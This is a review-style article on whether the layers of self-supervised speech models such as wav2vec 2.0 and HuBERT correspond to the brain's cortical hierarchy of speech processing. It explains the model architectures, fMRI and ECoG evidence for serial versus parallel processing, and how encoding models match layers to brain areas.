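# Do the layers of speech models mirror the cortical hierarchy of speech processing?

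## The question, the levels of speech and the models

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from recorded speech without transcripts. Engineers hide parts of a recording and train the network to predict the hidden parts, or to pick them out from a set of candidates. The network is a stack of a dozen or more layers. The first layer processes the audio, and each later layer computes new numbers from those the layer below it produced. Engineers built two of these models, wav2vec 2.0 (2020) and HuBERT (2021), for speech recognition, and neuroscientists soon began using them too.

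Researchers became interested in this question because the human brain also appears to process speech in stages. Signals from the ear pass through the brainstem to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. On a long-standing account, successive cortical areas extract acoustic detail, then speech sounds, then words and their meaning. Several groups have since reported that the stages in the models line up with those in the brain. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (Vaidya, Jain and Huth, 2022) makes the strongest claim. It suggests an "isomorphism", a correspondence that preserves structure, between the depth of a model's layers, the presumed stages of speech analysis and the representation of speech in the cortex. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) reports that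 the functional hierarchy of wav2vec 2.0 aligns with the cortical one. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison down to the auditory nerve and makes the weaker claim that the hierarchies correlate.

Whatever the verb, the claim bundles together three statements:

1. Information in the model is ordered by depth. Early layers carry acoustic detail, and deeper layers carry phonemes and words.
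2. Information in the cortex is ordered by area. Areas near the point where sound arrives carry acoustic detail, and areas further on carry speech sounds, words and meaning.
3. The two orders match. Activity in early layers best predicts the responses of early areas, and activity in deeper layers best predicts the responses of later ones.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A model could sort its information by depth while the cortex handles several levels at once in the same patch of tissue. Both could be ordered and still disagree, for instance if words became easy to read out of a model at a shallower layer than phonemes did. Areas could also line up with layers for a reason that has little to do with phonemes or words. For example, both layers and brain areas may differ in how much of the surrounding sound they draw on, which could be enough to produce an orderly match between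 them.

### From a pressure wave to a meaning

What "acoustic", "phonetic", "lexical" and "semantic" refer to is easiest to see by following one spoken word. Take "boat", said in 400 milliseconds.

A microphone records the word "boat" as a waveform, the rise and fall of air pressure over time. Speech models usually take in 16,000 measurements per second, so a 0.4-second recording of "boat" becomes 6,400 numbers, none of which means anything on its own.

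A spectrogram makes the pattern visible. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures the energy in each window at each frequency. With a common setting (25-millisecond windows, a new one every 10 milliseconds, 80 frequency bands), "boat" becomes a picture about 40 columns wide and 80 rows high. The /b/ shows up as a brief burst and the vowel as horizontal bands of energy called formants. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract, and they shift as the tongue and lips move.

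Spectrotemporal features describe how the spectrogram changes across frequency and time. Researchers compute them by passing filters over the spectrogram, each tuned to a particular rate of change across frequency, time, or both. *Speech Computations of the Human Superior Temporal Gyrus* (Bhaya-Grossman and Chang, 2022) describes how the movement of the second formant separates "ba" from "da" and "ga", and how the delay between the burst and the start of vocal-cord vibration separates "ba", where it is close to zero, from "pa", where it is roughly 50 milliseconds. Spectrotemporal features are not specific to language, since other sounds, such as a door slamming, have them too.

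The phonetic level of speech consists of phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another in a given language. For example, changing the last phoneme of "boat" from /t/ to /n/ gives "bone". Each phoneme is a combination of articulatory features, which describe how the speaker makes it. For /b/ these are voicing (the vocal cords vibrate), a bilabial place of articulation (both lips move) and a plosive manner (the lips close, then release a burst of air). Vaidya and colleagues used 14 such features to describe every phoneme in the stories that their participants heard.

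Phonemes are hard to identify from a spectrogram because their acoustic form varies so much. Gwilliams, Bhaya-Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Architecture of Speech Comprehension in the Human Brain*, point out that the same word looks very different on a spectrogram when different people say it, even if their vocal tracts are of similar size. The listener has to discard a lot of acoustic detail to recover what the utterances share.

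The next level is the lexical level, where the listener identifies the word. Speakers don't reliably leave silence on either side of a word like "boat", so the listener must find where the word starts and ends as well as identify its phonemes. The semantic level, which concerns meaning, comes only after this. At that level "boat" is close to "ship" and "canoe", though neither sounds like it. The link between a word's sound and its meaning is arbitrary and has to be learned.

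Knowing a word is different from knowing what it means. People with semantic-variant primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative disease centred on the front of the temporal lobes, can repeat words accurately while having great difficulty understanding them. The field's standard tools often don't separate the two kinds of knowledge. For example, the word feature that Vaidya and colleagues used, a list of 985 numbers for each word, was meant to capture lexical and semantic information together, so a brain response that it predicts could reflect either.

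The speech signal also carries the rhythm of syllables, the melody of a sentence and the identity of the speaker, none of which has an obvious place among these levels.

### The route through the brain

The cochlea, in the inner ear, splits sound by frequency, and the auditory nerve carries the result to the brainstem. From there the signal passes through the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and then the auditory part of the thalamus before it reaches the cortex.

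It arrives mainly at primary auditory cortex, on Heschl's gyrus, a ridge on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. The ridge is hidden inside the Sylvian fissure, the deep groove that separates the temporal lobe from the frontal and parietal lobes above it. According to *Descriptive anatomy of Heschl’s gyri in 430 healthy volunteers, including 198 left-handers*, primary auditory cortex occupies the medial two-thirds of the gyrus, the part nearer the middle of the head, and a hemisphere can have one to three such gyri. Studies that average over the whole of Heschl's gyrus therefore mix primary cortex with some of its neighbours. Millet and colleagues acknowledge this by labelling the region "A1 and A2", for primary and secondary auditory cortex. Neurons in the primary area respond mostly to narrow bands of frequency, and their responses peak on average about 40 milliseconds after the sound.

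The superior temporal gyrus (STG), the long ridge along the top of the temporal lobe's outer face, lies just to the side. It holds non-primary auditory cortex and responds more strongly to complex sounds such as speech than to pure tones. Small patches of it respond to phonetic features, for example to plosives as a group. The evidence is causal as well as correlational. Gwilliams and colleagues recount that damage to the left posterior STG, or electrical stimulation of the left STG during surgery, can impair the ability to tell phonemes apart. The superior temporal sulcus is the groove below the gyrus. When a patient can no longer understand single words, and a broader loss of concepts doesn't explain it, the damage tends to include the middle and posterior parts of the left STG and this sulcus.

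The late language regions are more scattered and include the angular gyrus (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet), the anterior temporal lobe, the middle temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Researchers link the first three mainly to word meaning and the inferior frontal gyrus more to grammar. Vaidya and colleagues also count the precuneus, on the inner face of the hemisphere, among the areas that handle meaning.

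Listing the areas in this order suggests that each one passes its output to the next, which is disputed. In *The Cortical Organization of Speech Processing*, Hickok and Poeppel (2007) proposed parallel routes from sound to word, and Gwilliams and colleagues describe the whole system as highly parallel.

### How wav2vec 2.0 works

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, built the network in two parts, one on top of the other.

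The lower part is a stack of seven convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters along its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The filters move 5 positions at a time in the first layer and 2 at a time in the other six, so the stack produces one "frame" for every 320 samples (5 × 2⁶), or 20 milliseconds of sound. Each frame is a list of 512 numbers, and the 6,400 samples of "boat" become about 20 frames. Each frame is computed from a window of only 25 milliseconds, so a frame in the middle of the vowel contains nothing about the /b/ before it.

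That changes in the upper part, which has 12 transformer layers in the standard-sized model and 24 in the large one. Each transformer layer uses attention to compute, for every frame, a set of weights over all the frames in the clip. It uses these weights to blend information from those frames, then adds the blend to the frame's existing information. Training clips for the standard model can last up to 15.6 seconds, so a frame inside "boat" can draw on the whole sentence, including later words. As Li and colleagues note, each successive layer of a purely convolutional network necessarily covers a wider stretch of sound, whereas every transformer layer, including the first, can draw on the entire clip. If deeper transformer layers do use more context, this is therefore a result of training rather than a constraint of the architecture.

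Training starts with masking. The procedure picks 6.5% of the frames at random as starting points and masks ten consecutive frames from each, replacing every masked frame with one shared vector that the network also learns. The masked stretches can overlap. Together they take up about 49% of the frames, and they average 299 milliseconds, long enough to cover most of the word "boat".

The network then has to identify what was in each gap, and the answer it must find is a simplified version of the convolutional output. A separate module replaces each original frame with a combination of two entries, one from each of two learned codebooks of 320 entries, which allows 102,400 possible codes. For a masked frame at time $t$, the procedure takes the true code $q_t$ and mixes it with 100 distractors, codes from other masked frames of the same utterance. The transformer's output $c_t$ should resemble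 the true code more than any distractor. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction), the sum runs over all 101 candidates and $\kappa$ is a constant, set to 0.1. A network that guessed blindly would be right about once in 101 attempts. This is the contrastive objective. Because the distractors come from the same utterance, recognising the speaker or the room is of little help; the network needs to know which sound belongs in the gap. A second, smaller loss pushes the model to use all its codebook entries about equally often, so that it cannot make the task trivial by giving everything the same code.

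### How HuBERT differs

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) kept this architecture almost unchanged, with the same seven convolutional layers and, in the standard size, the same 12 transformer layers, but replaced the task. HuBERT predicts the category of each hidden frame from a fixed list, rather than choosing among candidates drawn from the clip.

The categories come from clustering, in two rounds. In the first, Hsu and colleagues described each frame of the training audio with 39 conventional acoustic measurements (13 numbers that summarise the shape of the spectrum, plus their rates of change) and let an algorithm called k-means sort the frames into 100 clusters. The cluster numbers served as labels. They trained a network to predict the labels of masked frames, then took the output of its sixth transformer layer, sorted that into 500 clusters, and trained again with the new labels.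 The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

where $M$ is the set of masked frames, $z_t$ is the cluster label of frame $t$ and $\tilde X$ is the recording with its gaps. This is the masked-prediction objective.

The loss covers only masked frames because, if it covered only visible ones, the network would merely learn to imitate the clustering algorithm. To label a masked frame, the network has to learn regularities in how speech sounds follow one another. The clusters can be crude because, according to Hsu and colleagues, the consistency of the labels matters more than their correctness.

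The training target in wav2vec 2.0 comes from the convolutional output, so it describes 25 milliseconds of sound, whereas HuBERT's final targets come from a middle transformer layer, which already includes information from the surrounding sound. Training therefore pushes the top layers of the two models to produce rather different things.

Neither model receives text or phoneme labels during this process. The standard versions learn from LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of English audiobooks.

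### What a layer's representation is

When a trained network processes "boat", every transformer layer produces a list of 768 numbers for each of the 20 or so frames. This table of about 15,000 numbers is the layer's representation of the word, which papers also call its activations, embeddings or hidden states. The frames keep their order and spacing in every layer, so researchers can align any layer with the sound, and with a brain recording, moment by moment. A layer's depth refers only to the number of transformations between it and the audio.

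The representation depends on what else the network was given, so the same "boat" yields different numbers in a different sentence, or at the end of a clip instead of the middle. Vaidya and colleagues fed their models 64-second windows and kept only the output at the end of each, so that no representation could draw on words the listener had not yet heard. Millet and colleagues used 10-second windows. Studies also count layers differently. For the same basic architecture, Vaidya and colleagues counted 13 layers in HuBERT and Millet and colleagues counted 19 in wav2vec 2.0, because the second group included each of the seven convolutional layers.

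### Other models in the comparison

WavLM is closely related to HuBERT. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed noise or a second voice into some of the training clips and trained the network to predict the labels of the original, clean speech. They used up to 94,000 hours of audio, including podcasts and parliamentary debates.

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, so it is not self-supervised. Its encoder processes a spectrogram and its decoder writes out the text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) classes the method as weak supervision because the transcripts are not guaranteed to be accurate.

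Deep Speech 2 is an older supervised recogniser with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer processes the frames in order and passes a running summary from each to the next, whereas a transformer processes all frames at once. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) put several recurrent layers, running both forwards and backwards in time, on top of one to three convolutional layers and trained the whole network to transcribe speech letter by letter. *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017) examines a version with seven recurrent layers and a lighter one with five. Vaidya and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used versions with five. Recurrent networks can also be self-supervised. APC, a small model in the comparison by Vaidya and colleagues, has three recurrent layers and learns by predicting upcoming sound.

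### Two ways of recording the brain

The brain data depend largely on what the instrument can detect. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. It covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, so researchers can use it on healthy volunteers. Vaidya and colleagues scanned six people who each listened to more than five hours of stories, while Millet and colleagues pooled public recordings of 412 people, who listened for about an hour.

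fMRI measures timing poorly. The scanner takes one image every two seconds, and a speech model produces 100 frames in that time. The stories that Vaidya and colleagues played contained about 57,900 words, or roughly six per image. The blood response is also delayed and spreads over several seconds. fMRI therefore can't resolve what happens between the /b/ and the /t/ of "boat", or show directly which area responded first. Each measurement also sums over all the neurons in a small volume of brain, called a voxel.

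Electrocorticography (ECoG) has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Surgeons lay a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain, and each electrode picks up the electrical activity of the thousands of neurons beneath it. Researchers usually analyse the strength of the fast fluctuations in this activity. Li and colleagues used fluctuations between 70 and 150 cycles per second and kept one value every 10 milliseconds, which is more often than the models produce a frame and often enough to follow single phonemes.

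But only patients with epilepsy or brain tumours have such electrodes, and clinical need decides where the sheet goes. Li and colleagues had nine English-speaking participants, all with electrodes over the left hemisphere, and did not analyse the frontal areas or other language regions beyond auditory cortex. Even within auditory cortex, coverage is uneven. A sheet on the outer surface of the temporal lobe covers the STG but misses Heschl's gyrus, which, as *Sparse Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Based on Multi-Unit and High-Gamma Responses* illustrates, is visible only when the brain is cut open along the Sylvian fissure. Li and colleagues reached it by placing a second, smaller grid inside the fissure in four patients, which gave them 81 contacts over Heschl's gyrus against 472 over the STG. In *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech*, Khalighinejad,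 Patel and colleagues (2021) recorded directly from the gyrus in eight patients, and they attribute the uncertainty about its role in speech to how hard such recordings are to get.

The stages below the cortex are harder to record from. For the auditory nerve and the midbrain, Li and colleagues used biophysical simulations instead of human recordings. They ran the sentences through 50 simulated nerve fibres and 100 simulated midbrain neurons, so at these two stages their study compares a speech model with another computer model.

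## What brain recordings show about the order of speech processing

Neuroscientists agree more about which kinds of information each cortical area carries than about how the information gets there. *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing* (de Heer, Huth and colleagues, 2017) describes the classical view as a series of steps in which primary auditory cortex processes the spectrum of the sound, secondary areas process phonemes, and areas further down the side of the temporal lobe process words. In the last step, a network of temporal, parietal and frontal areas combines the meanings of the words.

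In Hickok and Poeppel's 2007 version, the chain splits into two streams. The lower stream leads from speech sounds to meaning, and the upper one leads from speech sounds to the movements of speaking. Both still begin in the auditory cortex of the temporal lobe, so speech reaches the frontal lobe only after the auditory cortex has processed it.

A chain of this kind implies that information becomes more abstract from one area to the next, that later areas respond later, and that later areas stop working properly if an earlier one fails. Most of the evidence for a cortical hierarchy of speech concerns only the increase in abstraction.

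### Evidence for a graded order

De Heer and colleagues used fMRI to scan seven people, including two of the researchers, while they listened to about two hours of autobiographical stories told on stage. The researchers described the stories with three sets of features. Eighty spectral features gave the energy in frequency channels modelled on the cochlea, 22 articulatory features described each phoneme, and 985 semantic features recorded how often each word occurs near each of 985 common words in a large body of text. For every voxel, they fitted a regression from each set to the brain response and tested it on a new ten-minute story. They then used variance partitioning to find how much of the response each set explained that the other two did not.

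Spectral features explained the most on their own 10 to 30 millimetres inward of the crest of the STG, around Heschl's gyrus. Articulatory features did so around the crest itself, and semantic features 5 to 40 millimetres outward of it, in and around the superior temporal sulcus. The centres of the three regions followed this order, from the middle of the head outwards, in both hemispheres of all seven listeners.

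There is a lot of overlap within this order. In the left hemisphere's auditory cortex, which in this study includes association areas as well as the primary area, prediction scores averaged 0.24 for spectral features, 0.27 for articulatory features and 0.26 for semantic features. Beyond auditory cortex, semantic features predicted best. In the left hemisphere, they scored 0.26 in Broca's area, a speech area in the frontal lobe, compared with 0.11 for spectral and 0.16 for articulatory features. In the cortex outside the speech areas, they scored 0.23, compared with 0.04 and 0.07. The spectral or semantic features could also explain most of what the articulatory features explained.

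Semantic features also explained responses as early as the outer part of the STG, which surprised de Heer and colleagues. They suggest that later areas may be sending signals back, but fMRI is too slow to show which way a signal travels. The result might also be explained by some other property of the stories, such as intonation, that correlates with meaning.

The levels of speech are always correlated in natural stories, so Evans and Davis (2015), in *Hierarchical Organization of Auditory and Motor Representations in Speech Perception*, designed their stimuli to separate them. They played syllables in different voices and in two degraded forms that drastically changed the acoustics but not the syllable. In their fMRI data, primary auditory cortex distinguished the acoustic forms but not the syllables, while the somatomotor cortex, which controls and senses movement, showed the reverse. Results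 in the temporal lobe fell between the two. Isolated syllables contain essentially no words or meanings, so the study supports only the lower part of the processing order, but it doesn't rely on regression to separate correlated features.

Electrical recordings provide evidence about the middle stages of processing. Mesgarani and colleagues (2014), in *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus*, found that single electrodes over the superior temporal gyrus (STG) responded to groups of phonemes with a shared articulatory feature, such as plosives or nasals, rather than to individual phonemes. They related this selectivity to spectrotemporal patterns shared by the phonemes in each group. An STG site that prefers plosives may therefore be detecting a brief burst of energy across many frequencies. Because "acoustic" and "phonetic" can describe the same response, the boundary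 between those levels is hard to locate in the cortex.

The boundary between phoneme and word processing is also hard to find. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* compares fMRI models based on single phonemes, pairs and triplets. The models based on pairs did best in a large region on the side of the temporal lobe, which overlaps with the region involved in retrieving words.

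Keshishian, Akkol and colleagues (2023), in *Joint, distributed and hierarchically organized encoding of linguistic features*, tested more levels at once. They recorded from electrodes in the auditory cortex of neurosurgical patients listening to natural speech, and looked for responses to phonetic features, phonotactics (how likely a sequence of phonemes is in the language), word frequency, and how a word relates to others in sound and in meaning. They found responses to all of these, in temporal order and spread over the auditory cortex. Sites further from primary auditory cortex, which responded with longer delays, encoded the higher levels but also continued to encode the lower ones. Keshishian and colleagues therefore describe a hierarchy that accumulates information, whereas in the classical account each stage replaces the acoustic detail with something more abstract.

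### Integration windows

Areas also differ in how much sound they combine. An integration window is the stretch of time within which a change in the sound can alter a neural response. Columbia University's *Characterizing the temporal processing of speech in the human auditory cortex*, a research project summary, explains that the cortex needs long windows because recognising a word means combining sound over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, far longer than a response in the auditory nerve lasts.

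Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale temporal integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex*, measured these integration windows with electrodes in neurosurgical patients. They played the same short segments of sound with different sounds before and after them, and found how long a segment had to be before its neighbours stopped affecting the response to it. The windows ranged from about 50 to 400 milliseconds and lengthened with distance from primary auditory cortex. Sites with windows below about 200 milliseconds responded mainly to spectrotemporal features, while sites with longer windows responded mainly to categories of sound such as speech or music.

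Auditory cortex seems to integrate mostly over fixed amounts of time, whatever linguistic units fall inside them. If some sites had longer windows because they integrated over complete units, such as syllables or words, those windows should stretch when the speaker slows down. In a 2025 follow-up, Norman-Haignere and colleagues stretched and compressed recorded speech, and the windows hardly changed, even in areas outside primary cortex that are strongly involved in speech.

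The evidence at longer timescales comes from artificially regular speech. *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension* reports an experiment in which listeners heard four syllables, two phrases and one sentence per second. Electrodes that followed the syllable rhythm were common in Heschl's gyrus. The phrase rhythm appeared mostly in the superior temporal lobe, and the sentence rhythm appeared at fewer sites, in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Following the syllable rhythm requires no knowledge of the language, because the loudness of the sound has the same rhythm.

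These findings make any map of speech levels harder to interpret. Phonemes are short, words are longer and meanings develop over sentences, so an area that merely averages over a longer stretch of sound will tend to look more linguistic. The progressions from acoustic to semantic and from short to long time windows run over the same stretch of cortex, and researchers using regression on natural speech can easily mistake one for the other.

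### Simultaneous responses in auditory cortex

If primary auditory cortex feeds the STG, it should respond before the STG does. Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues (2021) could test this in *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex* because some of their patients had electrode grids inside the Sylvian fissure, on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. They used the grids and some depth electrodes to record from 636 sites in the left hemispheres of nine patients, covering Heschl's gyrus, neighbouring areas and the STG.

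Three areas responded fastest to the start of a sentence: the inner, rear part of Heschl's gyrus (the primary area), the planum temporale just behind it, and a small zone in the posterior STG. Their delays did not differ significantly. The signals from Heschl's gyrus and the posterior STG zone matched best with no time shift between them. The rest of the STG and the front of the upper surface responded later.

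The fast zone in the STG is not a second primary area. Its sites fired at the onset of a sentence and then went nearly quiet, and their responses to pure tones had several peaks, whereas those in primary cortex had one. Hamilton and colleagues propose that the zone receives its own input from the thalamus, which has several auditory divisions. Anatomists have traced fibres from some of these divisions directly to the outer auditory areas, bypassing the primary one.

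The fast zone is small, however. Only 15 electrodes showed the onset pattern, 13 of them in the posterior STG. With groups this small, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that their timing is identical. The sites that encoded phonetic features were mostly in the middle STG, which responded later. Timing alone doesn't rule out the possibility that the STG detects the start of speech early but can identify the sounds only after primary cortex has processed them.

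The stimulation experiments address that possibility more directly. In seven patients, Hamilton and colleagues passed small currents through individual electrodes. At 20 sites on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, including Heschl's gyrus, patients heard sounds that weren't there, such as running water or buzzing. They could still repeat every word the experimenters played, and often reported hearing the word and the phantom sound at the same time. At 14 sites on the outer STG, patients heard no phantom sounds but had trouble making out the words. They commonly gave reports such as "I could hear you speaking but can't make out the words."

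The researchers also describe a 33-year-old man whose seizures began in his left Heschl's gyrus. Surgeons used electrodes already in place to destroy the gyrus with heat while he was awake and talking. His hearing tests and speech comprehension were normal afterwards.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict chain running through the left Heschl's gyrus. They might still fit a chain that uses both hemispheres, because neither the stimulation nor the operation touched the right side. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that sound information could travel from the right primary cortex to the right STG and then across to the left STG. They think full compensation is unlikely, since disrupting the left STG alone impairs comprehension, but that shows only that the left STG is needed, not where its input comes from. The operation is better evidence than the stimulation, because a current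 of one or two milliamps at one point may leave most of the gyrus working, but it is a single case.

### Early responses in the frontal lobe

Hullett, Leonard and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to the frontal lobe, the supposed end of the chain, in *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes*. They recorded from 17 patients, chosen because their electrode grids covered both the STG and the frontal lobe, as the patients listened passively to sentences. Three frontal areas responded: the inferior frontal gyrus, the middle of the precentral gyrus (part of the motor system) and the lower sensorimotor cortex, which controls the mouth and throat.

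Some of these frontal sites responded within 80 milliseconds, as early as the earliest sites in the STG. To compare the fastest sites in each area, Hullett and colleagues included only those that responded before a cutoff, which they varied from 80 to 720 milliseconds. Response times in the frontal areas and the STG did not differ significantly for cutoffs up to 200 milliseconds in the left hemisphere and 240 in the right.

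They then found that models based on the spectrogram predicted the early frontal responses better than models based on word meaning did. These early frontal sites also responded most strongly to the same frequencies and rates of change as early sites in the STG. For sites that responded after 200 milliseconds, the two kinds of model predicted the responses about equally well.

Part of the frontal lobe appears to receive information about the sound quickly, though early responses were less typical there than in the superior temporal gyrus (STG). Of the sites whose responses the researchers modelled, 84% of those in the STG began responding within 200 milliseconds, compared with 60% in the inferior frontal gyrus and 63% in the middle precentral gyrus. Frontal responses were also weaker and rarer. In brain scans of 842 other people, Hullett and colleagues found possible fibre tracts from the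 thalamus and Heschl's gyrus to the frontal lobe. They call this part exploratory because the scanning method has limited accuracy for crossing fibres and small neighbouring structures. Their account keeps the classical hierarchy and adds a fast route to the frontal lobe.

Other recordings suggest that the frontal lobe responds later than the auditory cortex. Viswanathan, Rupp and colleagues, in *Intracranial Mapping of Response Latencies and Task Effects for Spoken Syllable Processing*, recorded from electrodes that reach deep into the brain while playing patients the syllables "bee" and "pea". Response delays rose from a few tens of milliseconds in Heschl's gyrus to several tens in the STG and the superior temporal sulcus, and to hundreds in the frontal cortex. Some frontal sites responded only when patients had to say which syllable they had heard. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues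 (2022), in *Gamma Activation and Alpha Suppression within Human Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 29 patients as they classified words by meaning, and likewise found the earliest responses in the primary part of Heschl's gyrus and the planum temporale.

The two sets of results may both be right. Hullett and colleagues searched dense surface grids for the fastest sites in each area, and a small fast population would barely change a region's typical delay. Their patients also heard whole sentences instead of isolated syllables. They compared the frontal lobe with the STG, not with Heschl's gyrus, so the primary area could still respond first.

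### Several levels of context at once

The brain may process even a single phoneme in parallel. In *Parallel processing in speech perception with local and global representations*, Brodbeck, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022) asked how much context the brain uses when a new phoneme arrives. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to record 12 people listening to 47 minutes of an audiobook. MEG tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it only roughly.

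Their measure was surprisal, which is high when a phoneme is unlikely given what came before:

$$I(ph_k) = -\log_2 p(ph_k \mid \text{context})$$

A phoneme with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one that is certain to occur has a surprisal of 0. The value depends on what counts as context. After the sounds "riv", "river" is more likely than "riviera", but a sentence about the French coast would change that. Brodbeck and colleagues calculated surprisal from three contexts: the preceding four phonemes regardless of word boundaries, the current word so far, and the current word so far together with the four words before it. For each context, they also calculated how uncertain a listener should be about what comes next.

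Brain responses to the phoneme-sequence, word and sentence contexts peaked at about the same time, at 94, 76 and 78 milliseconds respectively, with no significant differences. If processing moved up one level at a time, responses to the narrower contexts should have come first. Each kind of context improved predictions of new brain data after the researchers had accounted for the acoustics and the other two contexts. From about 205 milliseconds, the sentence context dominated, and activity spread from the superior temporal gyrus to lower parts of the temporal lobe.

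With 12 listeners, the study could have missed a short lag between levels. Still, sentence context affected the response to a phoneme within about 100 milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme where phonemes come first and sentences much later. The early responses to all three contexts also came from around the upper STG, so here the levels share a region. *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* suggests how the levels could coexist. In MEG recordings of 21 people listening to two hours of stories, the brain held several levels of language at the same time, each in a pattern of activity that kept changing. Higher levels were held for longer, in patterns that changed more slowly.

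### How far the accounts conflict

Brain areas can represent increasingly complex features of speech without passing signals from one area to the next, which resolves much of the apparent conflict. Suppose the thalamus sends the same signal to two areas. The first analyses it in narrow frequency bands over 50 milliseconds, and the second combines many bands over 300 milliseconds. A researcher would find simple acoustic features in the first and phonetic or lexical features in the second, with longer delays in the second, even though neither area sends anything to the other.

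Hamilton and colleagues, who argue most strongly against serial processing, found much the same map as de Heer and colleagues. Responses to speech grew stronger from the inner to the outer auditory areas, while responses to tones grew weaker. Heschl's gyrus and the planum temporale mostly encoded spectrotemporal detail and the absolute pitch of a voice. The superior temporal gyrus (STG) encoded phonetic features and relative pitch, which carries the melody of a sentence. Hamilton and colleagues also allow that processing may be serial at longer delays within the middle and anterior STG.

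The early frontal sites challenge the order of content as well as the route. On the classical map, the frontal lobe should hold the most processed information, yet some of its sites resemble early sites in the STG. Brodbeck and colleagues also found several levels in the same part of the cortex, as did Keshishian and colleagues, which counts against a neat map. There is good evidence that what areas mostly encode changes gradually from Heschl's gyrus through the STG to the superior temporal sulcus, but only weak evidence for a single chain in which each area depends on the one before. The frontal lobe's position in any such order is unsettled.

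### What a model would have to match

The layers of a speech model form a chain, each processing the output of the one before. If cortical areas also form a chain, the best-matching layer should get steadily deeper from Heschl's gyrus to the STG, the superior temporal sulcus and the frontal lobe, in the earliest responses as well as in the average. An orderly match in fMRI would be equally consistent with a chain and with areas that receive sound separately and process it to different degrees.

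If cortical areas receive inputs in parallel, their expected match to model layers is less orderly. The onset zone in the posterior STG should match shallow layers even though it lies outside primary cortex, and so should the fast frontal sites. The best layer for a given site could change over the few hundred milliseconds after a sound, as sentence context begins to dominate the response. If later areas keep acoustic detail while adding words, as Keshishian and colleagues found, then a deep layer that has lost this detail should predict them less well than a combination of shallow and deep layers. To match auditory cortex, a model would also need integration windows of the right length that stay nearly fixed when speech slows down.

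The accounts differ most over Heschl's gyrus, where speech models tend to predict responses weakly. If all input to the STG came through that gyrus, a model that matched the STG well and the gyrus poorly would be reaching the right result by the wrong steps. If the STG has its own input, the same model could be a reasonable account of that pathway but have no counterpart to the one involving Heschl's gyrus.

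## How a model layer is matched to speech features and to a brain area

A layer of HuBERT produces 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound, while an fMRI voxel yields one number every two seconds, and none of the 768 is designed to correspond to the voxel. Researchers connect the two with an encoding model, a regression that uses part of the recordings to learn a weighted sum of the layer's numbers that predicts the voxel's response. They then test the model on recordings not used to fit it. They repeat this for every layer and voxel to find which layer best predicts each brain area, though the answer depends on several choices in the method.

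### From sound to a predicted response

Researchers first choose how much sound the network receives. Vaidya and colleagues moved their 64-second window forward 10 milliseconds at a time and got a new list of 768 numbers at each step. The length of the window affects how well the network predicts brain recordings. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) tested seven lengths between half a second and 30 seconds on ECoG recordings of nine people listening to a podcast. HuBERT and Whisper predicted the recordings best with 30 seconds of sound, while WavLM did best with 5 seconds.

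The layer's output must then be reduced to the scanner's sampling rate, since it produces one list every 10 milliseconds, or 200 per fMRI image. Vaidya and colleagues did this with Lanczos resampling, a weighted average that removes changes too fast for the scanner to register. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for building encoding models, stresses that the average should cover everything within an image, not just the last item. After averaging, the remaining phonetic information is roughly which speech sounds were common over a couple of seconds.

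The blood response lags behind the sound, so the regression needs the layer's past output. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021) uses a typical solution, entering four copies of the features delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression weights each copy separately, so it estimates the shape of the delay for each voxel. Vaidya and colleagues also used four delays. Millet and colleagues instead blurred the activations with the same standard blood-response curve for every voxel. A fixed curve leaves far fewer weights to estimate, but it can lower the scores of areas whose blood response is unusually fast or slow.

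With four delays, a HuBERT layer supplies 768 × 4 = 3,072 features per image. If $x_t$ is the list of features for image $t$ and $y_t$ is the voxel's response, ridge regression chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(y_t - x_t^\top \beta\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Vaidya and colleagues had 5.4 hours of training data, or about 9,700 images, for each set of 3,072 weights. Without the penalty, the regression would use many of those weights to fit noise. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each voxel by repeatedly setting aside chunks of the training data and checking which value predicted them best.

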